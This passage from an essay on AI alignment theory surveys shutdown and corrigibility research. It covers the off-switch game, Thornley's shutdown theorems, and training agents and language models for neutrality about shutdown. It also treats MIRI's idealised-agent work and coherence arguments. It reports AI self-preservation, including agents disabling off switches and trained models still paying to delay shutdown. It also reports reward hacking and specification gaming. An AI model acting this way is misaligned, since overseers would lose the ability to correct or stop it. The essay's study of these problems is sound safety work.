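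Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot defers for the same reason that Good's agent looks at free evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result requires the person's choice to depend on how good the action is. If lightning blocked half of the robot's proposals at random, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

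People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This is less than the 2 from acting at once if e is above 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. With equal stakes, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, the person's error rate has to be below 5%, and if it is certain, it will defer only to someone who never errs.

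Sometimes we would want a robot not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly sure of itself will also stop a competent adult from switching it off.

In their own model of human error, a person is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 is. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

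Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the probability of permission rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the value that would be lost by overruling if the person chose at random. Deferring is most valuable when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices closely follow the value of the action.

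*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, as the 0.4 threshold shows.

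Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot achieves the most when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A more uncertain robot defers more readily but is less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

### Ways for deference to fail

*Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, is one of several challenges to this approach, and the game's assumptions suggest where the approach could fail.

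Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the robot has no other way to learn what the person wants. Suppose it could disable the switch, find out what the person wants through research that reduces its payoff by 1, and then decide. That would be worth 6 − 1 = 5. Deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time is worth 4, so the robot would disable the switch.

The robot also needs roughly the right beliefs about what people might want. Suppose a programming error makes it 99% sure that the action is good, when the evidence supports only 60%. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and that deferring to someone who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it bypasses anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Based on the evidence, acting is worth only 2, and deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time would be worth 4.

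Soares and colleagues had already described a worse version of this, in which an agent has to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can just tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. No complaint could correct its mistaken goal, because it is uncertain about what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction is what matters.

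The comparison with Good's theorem depends on the robot maximising expected utility. An agent with a different attitude to risk might turn down free information, including the information in a person's decision. An agent need not be a perfect reasoner to treat an order to stop as evidence of a mistake, but a guarantee that it will always obey requires correct assumptions about both the agent and the person.

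### Learning while people interrupt

The work above concerns an agent that already knows about its switch, but interruptions can also affect what a system learns during training. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 8 for crossing a yard and 5 for going around it. A supervisor stops half of its crossings, and a stopped crossing earns nothing. If the robot learns by averaging the rewards it receives, it will value crossing at 4 and start going around, even on days when the supervisor is away.

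Laurent Orseau, who had worked on the delusion box, studied this problem with Armstrong in 2016. According to a summary by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong modelled an interruption as a forced change to the agent's policy. They showed that "off-policy" learning methods still find the best policy for the given reward, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. An off-policy method estimates the value of a step by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if something else did. The delivery robot would therefore still value crossing at 8.

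This result needs much less idealisation than the off-switch game because it concerns learning methods that engineers can run. It shows how to keep interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but it depends on treating the supervisor's intervention as a change to the robot's policy. A robot that plans with a model of the world in which the supervisor is an obstacle could still work out that it would get more reward by disabling the stop button.

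### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues assumed an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked how much of that assumption is necessary. He considers an agent with three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Each option affects only the probability of a press. His first theorem is that an agent which prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one, if the following conditions hold:

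- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and predicts what it would choose then.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting the better of two lotteries.

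If trying to prevent a press of the shutdown button lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the attempt moves 0.4 of the probability from a future the agent likes less to one it likes more. The proof does not require a utility function or unlimited computation, so one cannot dismiss it just because real machines are not perfect maximisers.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this theorem. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is difficult if the agent's preferences are also complete. In his example, an agent prefers discovering more facts to discovering fewer in a life of any given length. Suppose it can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long life to 3 in a short one. It can be indifferent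 between each short life and at most one long life, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

His third theorem concerns agents that have to give something up to influence the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow than 5 on each day. If it also prefers 5 on each day to 5 today followed by shutdown, transitivity implies that it prefers 4 and then 7 to 5 and then shutdown. It will therefore sacrifice one fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent, which prefers 1 today and 10 tomorrow to 5 on each day, would sacrifice four. Agents that prefer to shut down will also make sacrifices to do so. Patience usually makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the agent willing to sacrifice more to control the button.

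Thornley uses the theorems to guide designers, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone has to violate at least one of the conditions. The obvious one to violate is the condition that the agent does not care about tampering. He doubts that training an aversion to tampering would be safe enough, because researchers can't yet predict AI behaviour well enough to know that the aversion is strong and covers every kind of tampering.

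In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this makes the problem look harder than it is. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could prefer to keep running, but prefer to comply once somebody asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that carrying on might lead to disaster, as in the off-switch game. He argues that perfect alignment may be hard to achieve, but that an agent would have to be far from aligned to cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

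This is a fair objection to using the theorem as a forecast, since the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to train an agent that cares about such requests. The objection is less help to a designer who has to check that an agent cares enough, because an agent that weighs requests against other considerations may ignore one when enough is at stake.

The theorems also don't determine which preference a trained agent will have about its button. Thorstad discusses a 2023 attempt by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar to answer this. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in the situations it met in training. In a new situation, any reward function that favours shutting down can be altered by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the altered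 function favours staying on. When there are many such states, most of the reward functions the agent could have learned favour staying on.

Thorstad rejects the assumption about learning. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. His objection is convincing and resembles the one to Turner's theorem on power-seeking.

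### Giving up completeness

Thornley's own proposal is to train agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent has a preferential gap between some options, which differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit, but someone with a preferential gap between two careers may still have no preference after one employer adds £100 to the salary.

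*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both lives are short or both are long, but would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life. The preferences within each length should make the agent useful, and the missing preferences between lengths should stop it from using resources to change when it shuts down. A forum version of the paper describes the step from these gaps to safe behaviour only as plausible. The gaps need not make an agent exploitable if it takes its earlier choices into account. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines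 this idea with an approach like the off-switch game's, in which the AI tries to help a person whose utility it doesn't know.

The first experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins until it shuts down. Moving onto a button delays the shutdown. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents with a new reward function, called DReST, which they designed to encourage two habits: choosing at random between a short and a long life, and collecting as many coins as possible in whichever life the agent gets. Thorstad sets out the two measures of success:

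Neutrality = −Σ P(L = l) × log₂ P(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ P(L = l) × (expected coins in a life of length l) / (highest possible expected coins in that length)

P(L = l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a neutrality of 1. If it chooses one 90% of the time, its neutrality is 0.47, and if it always chooses the same one, its neutrality is 0. If an agent chooses each length half the time, and collects all the coins it could in the short life but only three quarters of them in the long one, its usefulness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. Thornley and colleagues found that their agents learned to be both neutral and useful. A revised version of their paper appeared in a machine-learning journal in December 2025.

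Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness doesn't show how much an agent loses by being neutral. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or two coins in five steps if it moves onto the button first. An ordinary agent always delays its shutdown and collects two coins. A perfectly neutral agent does so half the time and averages 1.5, yet both agents have a usefulness of 1. If the longer life offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. With two equally likely lengths of life, it never loses more than half of what it could have collected, but with more lengths it could lose a larger proportion. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and thinks we should accept it only if there is good evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

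The designers want the agent to stay neutral even when a longer life offers many more coins, because otherwise it would have a reason to interfere with the button in those cases. This neutrality also distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference. An agent with either might choose between two lives at random, but if the longer life gained a coin, an indifferent agent would choose it, whereas an agent with a gap would continue to choose at random.

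Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them on new boards. In the April version, the DReST agents were 11% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward under one standard training algorithm (PPO) and 18% under another (A2C). The paper's online summary, updated on 7 October, gives 11% and 17%. These comparisons use the measure of usefulness that Thorstad criticises, so they don't show that the DReST agents collected more coins overall.

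The researchers also applied the method to language models. In the October update, they reported that the order of the options partly explained some of their earlier results with these models. They repeated the experiments with larger models, randomised the order, and let the models reason before answering. They report that four models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b, learned to be neutral and useful in unfamiliar contexts too.

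In the experiment closest to Thornley's third theorem, language models could give something up to influence when they shut down. Before the correction, Cullen and colleagues reported that training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The order of the options may have affected these figures. Even if they are accurate, the trained models still did this about a quarter of the time, whereas an agent that fully met Thornley's aim would never do it.

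## The case for studying agents that cannot be built

Nobody can build AIXI, and Soares and colleagues did not intend their shutdown button for real use. Researchers studied both through unbounded analysis, which means working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it on real machines. The method was used mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. Defenders of the method cite the history of computer chess to support it.

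### What Poe got wrong about chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, supposedly a chess-playing automaton. But he also thought it was "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration" that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that wheels and gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that only a mind could choose a chess move, since no move follows necessarily from the position.

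Claude Shannon's 1950 solution shows how a machine can choose a chess move. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play has ended. The list is finite because the rules of chess prevent endless games. The machine scores each final position 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and works backwards. If it is the machine's turn, a position is worth the highest score among the positions one move later. If it is the opponent's turn, it is worth the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth 1 and −1, and another allows only replies worth 0. The first move is worth −1, because a good opponent will pick the reply worth −1, so the machine plays the second move.

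No computer can finish this search, so Shannon went on to describe programs that look a few moves ahead and score the positions they reach, for instance by counting pieces. In the 47 years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, programmers needed several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. If the program in the example has already scored the safe move at 0, it can abandon the other move as soon as it finds the reply worth −1.

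Defenders of unbounded analysis accept that such a solution may be decades away from a practical one. But they argue that someone who can't describe a solution even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the task involves, as Poe was. They think AI alignment is still at Poe's stage, because nobody can write a program for a beneficial AI, even one meant to run on an impossibly large computer. *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory* suggests that if programmers could make such a computer reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, they would have completed a large share of alignment research.

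Part of this argument is plain logic, since any program that runs on a real computer would also run on a bigger one. But people can have a working program without understanding it. Evolution produced chess players without a theory of chess, and training can produce a capable network that nobody could have written by hand. So people who don't know the unbounded solution may still be able to build a practical one, though they may be unable to explain why it works. That is tolerable for a translation program, whose users will notice and report its mistakes, but much less so in the case Wiener worried about, where nobody can correct the machine in time.

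### Three admitted pitfalls

The method's defenders describe three ways it can go wrong. The most obvious is that nobody can run the code, so mistakes may go unnoticed. A philosopher might write a formal theory of an ideal chess player that always makes the move with the most "goodness", and realise only when he tries to program it that he never specified what goodness depends on. Outlining the program would expose this mistake, but others can go unnoticed even when the specification is complete. Hutter published the formula for AIXI in 2000, but he and Leike did not prove until 2015 how badly the agent can perform with an unlucky choice of universal machine.

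A researcher can also simplify away the hard part of a problem. Suppose the question is how an agent could safely build a successor as capable as itself. An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But the agent would have to be larger than anything it simulated, so each generation would be smaller than the last, and the model would not help explain self-improvement. One warning sign is that the paper is too easy to write. Researchers can correct the problem by stating exactly what the model left out and requiring the next model to include it.

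The remaining pitfall is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. AIXI, for instance, cannot represent damage to its own hardware. If someone added a term to its formula for "the expected utility of everything that damages the agent's hardware" without specifying how to calculate it, the new formula would not define an agent.

### A cannonball in orbit

In 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that defends this kind of research by analogy. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but not calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, believes a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Alfonso can't see why this leads her to study cannonballs, since nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth wants to know how fast an ideal cannon on a perfectly spherical, airless Earth would have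 to fire a ball for it to circle the planet for ever. Anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find this question easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can answer it.

Newton's laws imply that a ball stays in orbit just above the Earth's surface if its speed v satisfies v² = g × r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and r is the Earth's radius (6.4 million metres). This gives about 7.9 kilometres per second. A real cannonball would burn up at that speed, but satellites a few hundred kilometres up, where there is almost no air, travel nearly as fast. Engineers could therefore use the ideal result after a small correction.

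Alfonso suspects that Beth wants a mathematical guarantee of success. She replies that nobody can have one, and that the aim is to raise the chance of success, which is now roughly zero. Rigorous reasoning about a simplified rocket might lead to a real one that works, whereas someone with a vague plan can answer every objection with "my rocket won't do that".

This is a good defence of simple models, but Yudkowsky chose a science in which simple models turned out to work. Spaceflight becomes easier to predict as a rocket leaves the atmosphere. The corresponding claim about AI, that systems come closer to the ideal agent as they become more capable, is one of the main points in dispute. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, since many other problems were at least as difficult as the theory. Engineers could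 also learn from rockets that exploded. The case for doing so much theory in advance depends on the belief that there would be no second attempt after a failed superintelligence, and Yudkowsky does not argue for that in the dialogue.

### Trusting a successor

Beth's cannonball stands for the tiling-agents problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out in 2013. They asked how an agent could approve a successor that shares its goal and can approve another in the same way, like identical tiles repeated across a floor. The agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, so it needs general grounds for trusting it. *Vingean reflection* compares the agent to Deep Blue's programmers, who could not foresee its moves against Kasparov but knew from how it searched that it was reasoning effectively towards a win.

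Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. Suppose a robot reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a second robot that also reasons in T. It would like to prove, among other things, that if its successor proves it is safe to open a valve, then it is safe to open the valve. Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes this impossible to do in a useful way. For any sentence P,

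if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

A robot that could prove its successor trustworthy about the valve could therefore already prove that opening the valve is safe, whether or not it is. If it could prove its successor trustworthy about every sentence, it could prove anything, including falsehoods, so its proofs would give no reason to believe their conclusions.

The robot can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions, which it calls clever but nonstandard, that avoid this decline. In each, an endless series of agents can justify activating one another without falling below a set level of deductive power. The obstacle also extends beyond theorem-proving robots. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective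 Agents* (2024) reports that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics that become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and it proposes two logics that avoid this.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) studies self-modification without requiring formal proofs. It concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function, as Omohundro's chess robot does. If an agent instead judged the future by the utility function it would have at that time, it could rewrite itself to be satisfied with anything.

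### What would happen if the agent acted differently

MIRI's researchers also found a problem in the expected-utility calculation. To compare actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one, but a deterministic program will take only one of them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examined two standard ways to evaluate the others. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the outcome and rates it by how good the outcome is likely to be if the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a blackmailer who can predict an agent could exploit it if it used either theory.

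Suppose a trading program sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has read its code and knows whether the scandal is real. She demands $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts it will refuse. Her message explains all this. An evidential program pays, because payment would be evidence that there is no scandal, although it can do nothing to prevent one. Before any message arrives, the expected losses in millions of dollars are

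- for a program that would pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- for a program that would refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

A causal program refuses this demand but gives in to a different one. The researcher releases a computer virus that will cost her and the program at least $150 million each unless the program sends her $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so the program pays. But she would not have released the virus against a program she expected to refuse. In both cases, the program does better if it chooses its whole policy in advance and sticks to it. Soares and Fallenstein thought choosing policies was promising. They also wanted a theory, which nobody had, of what would follow if a program gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

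Causal decision theory tells an agent to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and many philosophers and decision theorists think this is correct. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the two copies must act alike, so each gets a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. MIRI researchers and their collaborators later used Löb's theorem to show that programs need not be identical to cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate, and therefore both do cooperate. No opponent can exploit such a program, because it defects when it finds no proof that the other will cooperate.

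### Uncertainty about mathematics

An ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If its probabilities obey the usual laws, any claim it could in principle prove has a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a century to find. A bounded agent needs to be able to assign a 10% probability to a distant digit of π being 5. MIRI had one method that respected logical relations, for example by giving mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to no more than 1, and another that learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explains that the simple versions of these methods were incompatible, and that attempts to combine them led to *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published that September.

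A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose a tenth of the digits in an endless sequence are 5s, but the inductor kept pricing "this digit is 5" at 20 cents. A trader could sell a share for every digit, pay out 10 cents on average and keep making an average profit of 10 cents per share forever. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such prices eventually reflect patterns in mathematical claims long before anyone can prove the claims.

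"Eventually" may mean a very long time, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Soares defended an earlier algorithm with the same fault by pointing out that existing ideal methods could not be computed at all. A reviewer of that earlier work raised a more serious doubt about its relevance to safety. A system that fails to recognise a pattern can still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, so a guarantee that it will eventually find the pattern mainly concerns how powerful it is.

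### A list of what the ideal agent leaves out

Abram Demski and Garrabrant brought these difficulties together in *Embedded Agency* (2018). Unlike AIXI, a real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it cannot easily work out what would happen if it acted differently. It is also smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of the world. It can change itself or build successors, and it needs some assurance that the resulting agents will share its goal. It is made of parts, and one part may start to pursue a goal of its own.

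*Embedded Agency* is mostly a catalogue of open problems, though theorists had made progress on some of them. Soares cites work on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents like AIXI include one another among their hypotheses. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, sees time as the main obstacle to this agenda, because rigorous frameworks take a long time to develop and are unlikely to be ready if present deep-learning methods scale fairly directly to superintelligence.

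### Outside verdicts and MIRI's own

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to assess the quality of this research. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, and Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review the written ones. Reviewers admired a paper on making a theorem prover reason about itself, but generally found the rest technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and granted it $500,000 instead.

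The sample was not ideal. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and no external expert reviewed logical induction because MIRI had not yet written it up. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research was going well, unless they had much more time for discussion. That may have been true, but it left outsiders with no good way to check.

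Some reviewers doubted that real systems would face the Löbian obstacle. People trust their own reasoning from experience, without proving it sound, and an AI that reasons with probabilities could do the same. One reviewer suggested giving an agent enough levels of trust for some large, finite number of successors. Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic, and said that MIRI used logic because it was the best tool for stating claims about programs. He thought the finite solution would treat a symptom without explaining what was wrong. He also argued that if an ideal method doesn't work, heuristics that approximate it probably won't work well either.

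He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. The hope of influencing which kind came first has not worked out so far, since deep learning has produced the most capable systems without such an understanding. How hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human AI without one remains an open question.

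Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learners in 2011, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda as an Open Philanthropy programme officer. In a 2017 essay, he doubted that its results would apply to real systems and thought it more promising to train AI to reason as people do. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) nevertheless announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years.

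MIRI's leaders eventually became more pessimistic than Dewey. By the early 2020s, Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares were judging their work by whether it would solve alignment in time, so the theorems could still be correct and the problems real.

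### From ideal agents to cleaning robots

Meanwhile, some of the same concerns had entered mainstream machine learning. The four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, were also writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with John Schulman and Dan Mané. They described five problems that a cleaning robot might have:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
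- Reward hacking: it gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every piece of its work.
- Safe exploration: it experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learns to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

The robot that closes its eyes makes the same mistake as Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box, but an engineer could reproduce the robot's version with an ordinary learning algorithm. Resistance to shutdown was not one of the five problems. It is much harder to study in a system that has no model of its off switch, and machine-learning researchers at first worked mostly on problems they could already produce in simple systems.

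Some researchers moved from theory to experiments along with the ideas. Jan Leike, who had studied AIXI with Hutter, led the work on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), with Orseau and Everitt among his co-authors. Burden recounts that leading algorithms of the time performed very poorly in its small test environments, which covered side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration. Another environment contained a button that let the agent disable interruptions.

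### Which problems did theory find first?

Experimenters knew about specification gaming well before theorists analysed AIXI. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko gave credit to rules that had contributed to useful discoveries, and one rule earned credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. He had to stop them from gaining speed by falling over, and warned that evolution would exploit any error in the simulator that gave them free energy. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to produce an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They note that the algorithm would have evolved the intended circuit in a simulation, so testing it there would not have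 revealed the problem.

Experiments on rats had revealed wireheading decades before theorists analysed it. The theorists worked out when an agent gains by tampering with its reward and why such an agent would then protect itself, which no experiment had shown. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values as early as 2001, but Wiener had stated the core of that problem in 1960 without using an idealised agent.

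The claim that this research was early is stronger for self-protection and shutdown. Omohundro's argument and the 2015 work on corrigibility came before anyone had AI systems on which to test them properly. The basic point about self-protection needs little mathematics, although Wiener missed it. The failures of utility indifference better show what the method can do, because that proposal seems sensible until one works through the formal model.

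Theory also came first with the Löbian obstacle, but practical self-modifying systems have been built without solving it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that rewrites its own code, scores each new version on a set of tasks and keeps an archive of the versions. It does not have to prove that a new version is trustworthy. Such methods are now common, and Ren's (2026) survey of them, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, is 97 pages long. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a later post about the tiling agenda, suggested a compromise in which part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it trains becomes very powerful. That might make it easier to show that the AI will have a desirable property, whereas a good test score is evidence mainly about tasks like those in the test.

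## Whether advanced agents must act as if they maximise expected utility

Research on ideal agents is a good guide to future AI only if capable systems come to resemble them. Omohundro and Yudkowsky thought that mathematics gave a reason to expect this. They argued that an agent which does not act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes throw away money or other resources for nothing, and that a highly capable agent would not do so. AI safety researchers call this the coherence argument. Coherence here means having preferences that some utility function and some set of probabilities can represent. Stated exactly, the argument is:

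1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, then in some situations it will follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan that leaves it worse off, by its own ranking, than another plan it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced agents will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour. If the argument were sound, it would apply to every advanced AI, no matter who built it or how. Critics have attacked both premises and argued that the conclusion would let us predict almost nothing even if it were true.

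### A pump against circular preferences

The argument is most convincing when preferences are circular. Suppose the cargo-routing program has a booking at North dock and $100. It prefers East dock to North, South to East, and North to South, and it will pay $10 for each improvement. A broker can exploit these preferences with what philosophers call a money pump. The broker offers the program East in exchange for North and $10, then South for East and $10, then North for South and $10. The program accepts every time, and after three trades it is back at North with $70. Refusing every offer would have left it at North with $100, so its strategy is dominated. If the broker continues, the program will have no money left after ten trades.

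The program loses its money partly because it considers only the current trade. Suppose it knows that there will be at most three offers and that a refusal will end them. It can predict that it would accept the last one, so accepting South would lead to ending up at North, $30 poorer. It would rather be at East, $10 poorer, so it stops there and loses nothing by its own ranking. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps that also exploit agents that plan ahead, and Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms with arguments of this general kind in a 2022 book.

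### The twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that the coherence argument's conclusion is empty by itself, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let h be the whole history of the world up to the present step. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

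For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives an agent one point for each step on which it follows that policy. An agent that follows the policy for 100 steps gets 100, and an agent that departs from it gets less. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches, perhaps because random numbers drive its motors. The robot perfectly maximises the utility function defined this way for its own policy. The same is true of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips and of one that always chooses the option labelled "A", each with its own utility function. If we know only that an AI will maximise expected utility, we can't predict which of these behaviours to expect.

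One commenter found a gap in the construction. Suppose the robot's twitching would break it after 10 steps. It could depart from its policy once to prevent the damage, follow the policy for the other 99 steps, and score more than if it had never departed. Assigning no utility to any step after the first departure closes the gap. Another commenter thought that even this robot might be dangerous, since it would want resources to keep itself in working order. That would be true of an agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible, but this robot's motors move at random and it has no such goal. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns maximum utility to breaking down exactly then.

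The trick works because utility attaches to histories, which include the agent's own actions, rather than to the final state of the world. On this reading, even the routing program may have paid for a tour of three docks and received it. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

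Shah also pointed out that, in a world without uncertainty, the axioms require little more than that an agent which chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. He thought it would be very odd if that were enough to show that AI will take over the world. He made a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and its designers mistakenly give 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The only harm from that mistake could be the stubbed toe. The worry makes sense when the error concerns a broad goal that the agent pursues in every situation, but that already assumes the agent has such a goal.

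Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed agents for reasons unrelated to these theorems, so he was not arguing that AI is safe.

### Modelling agents that already have goals

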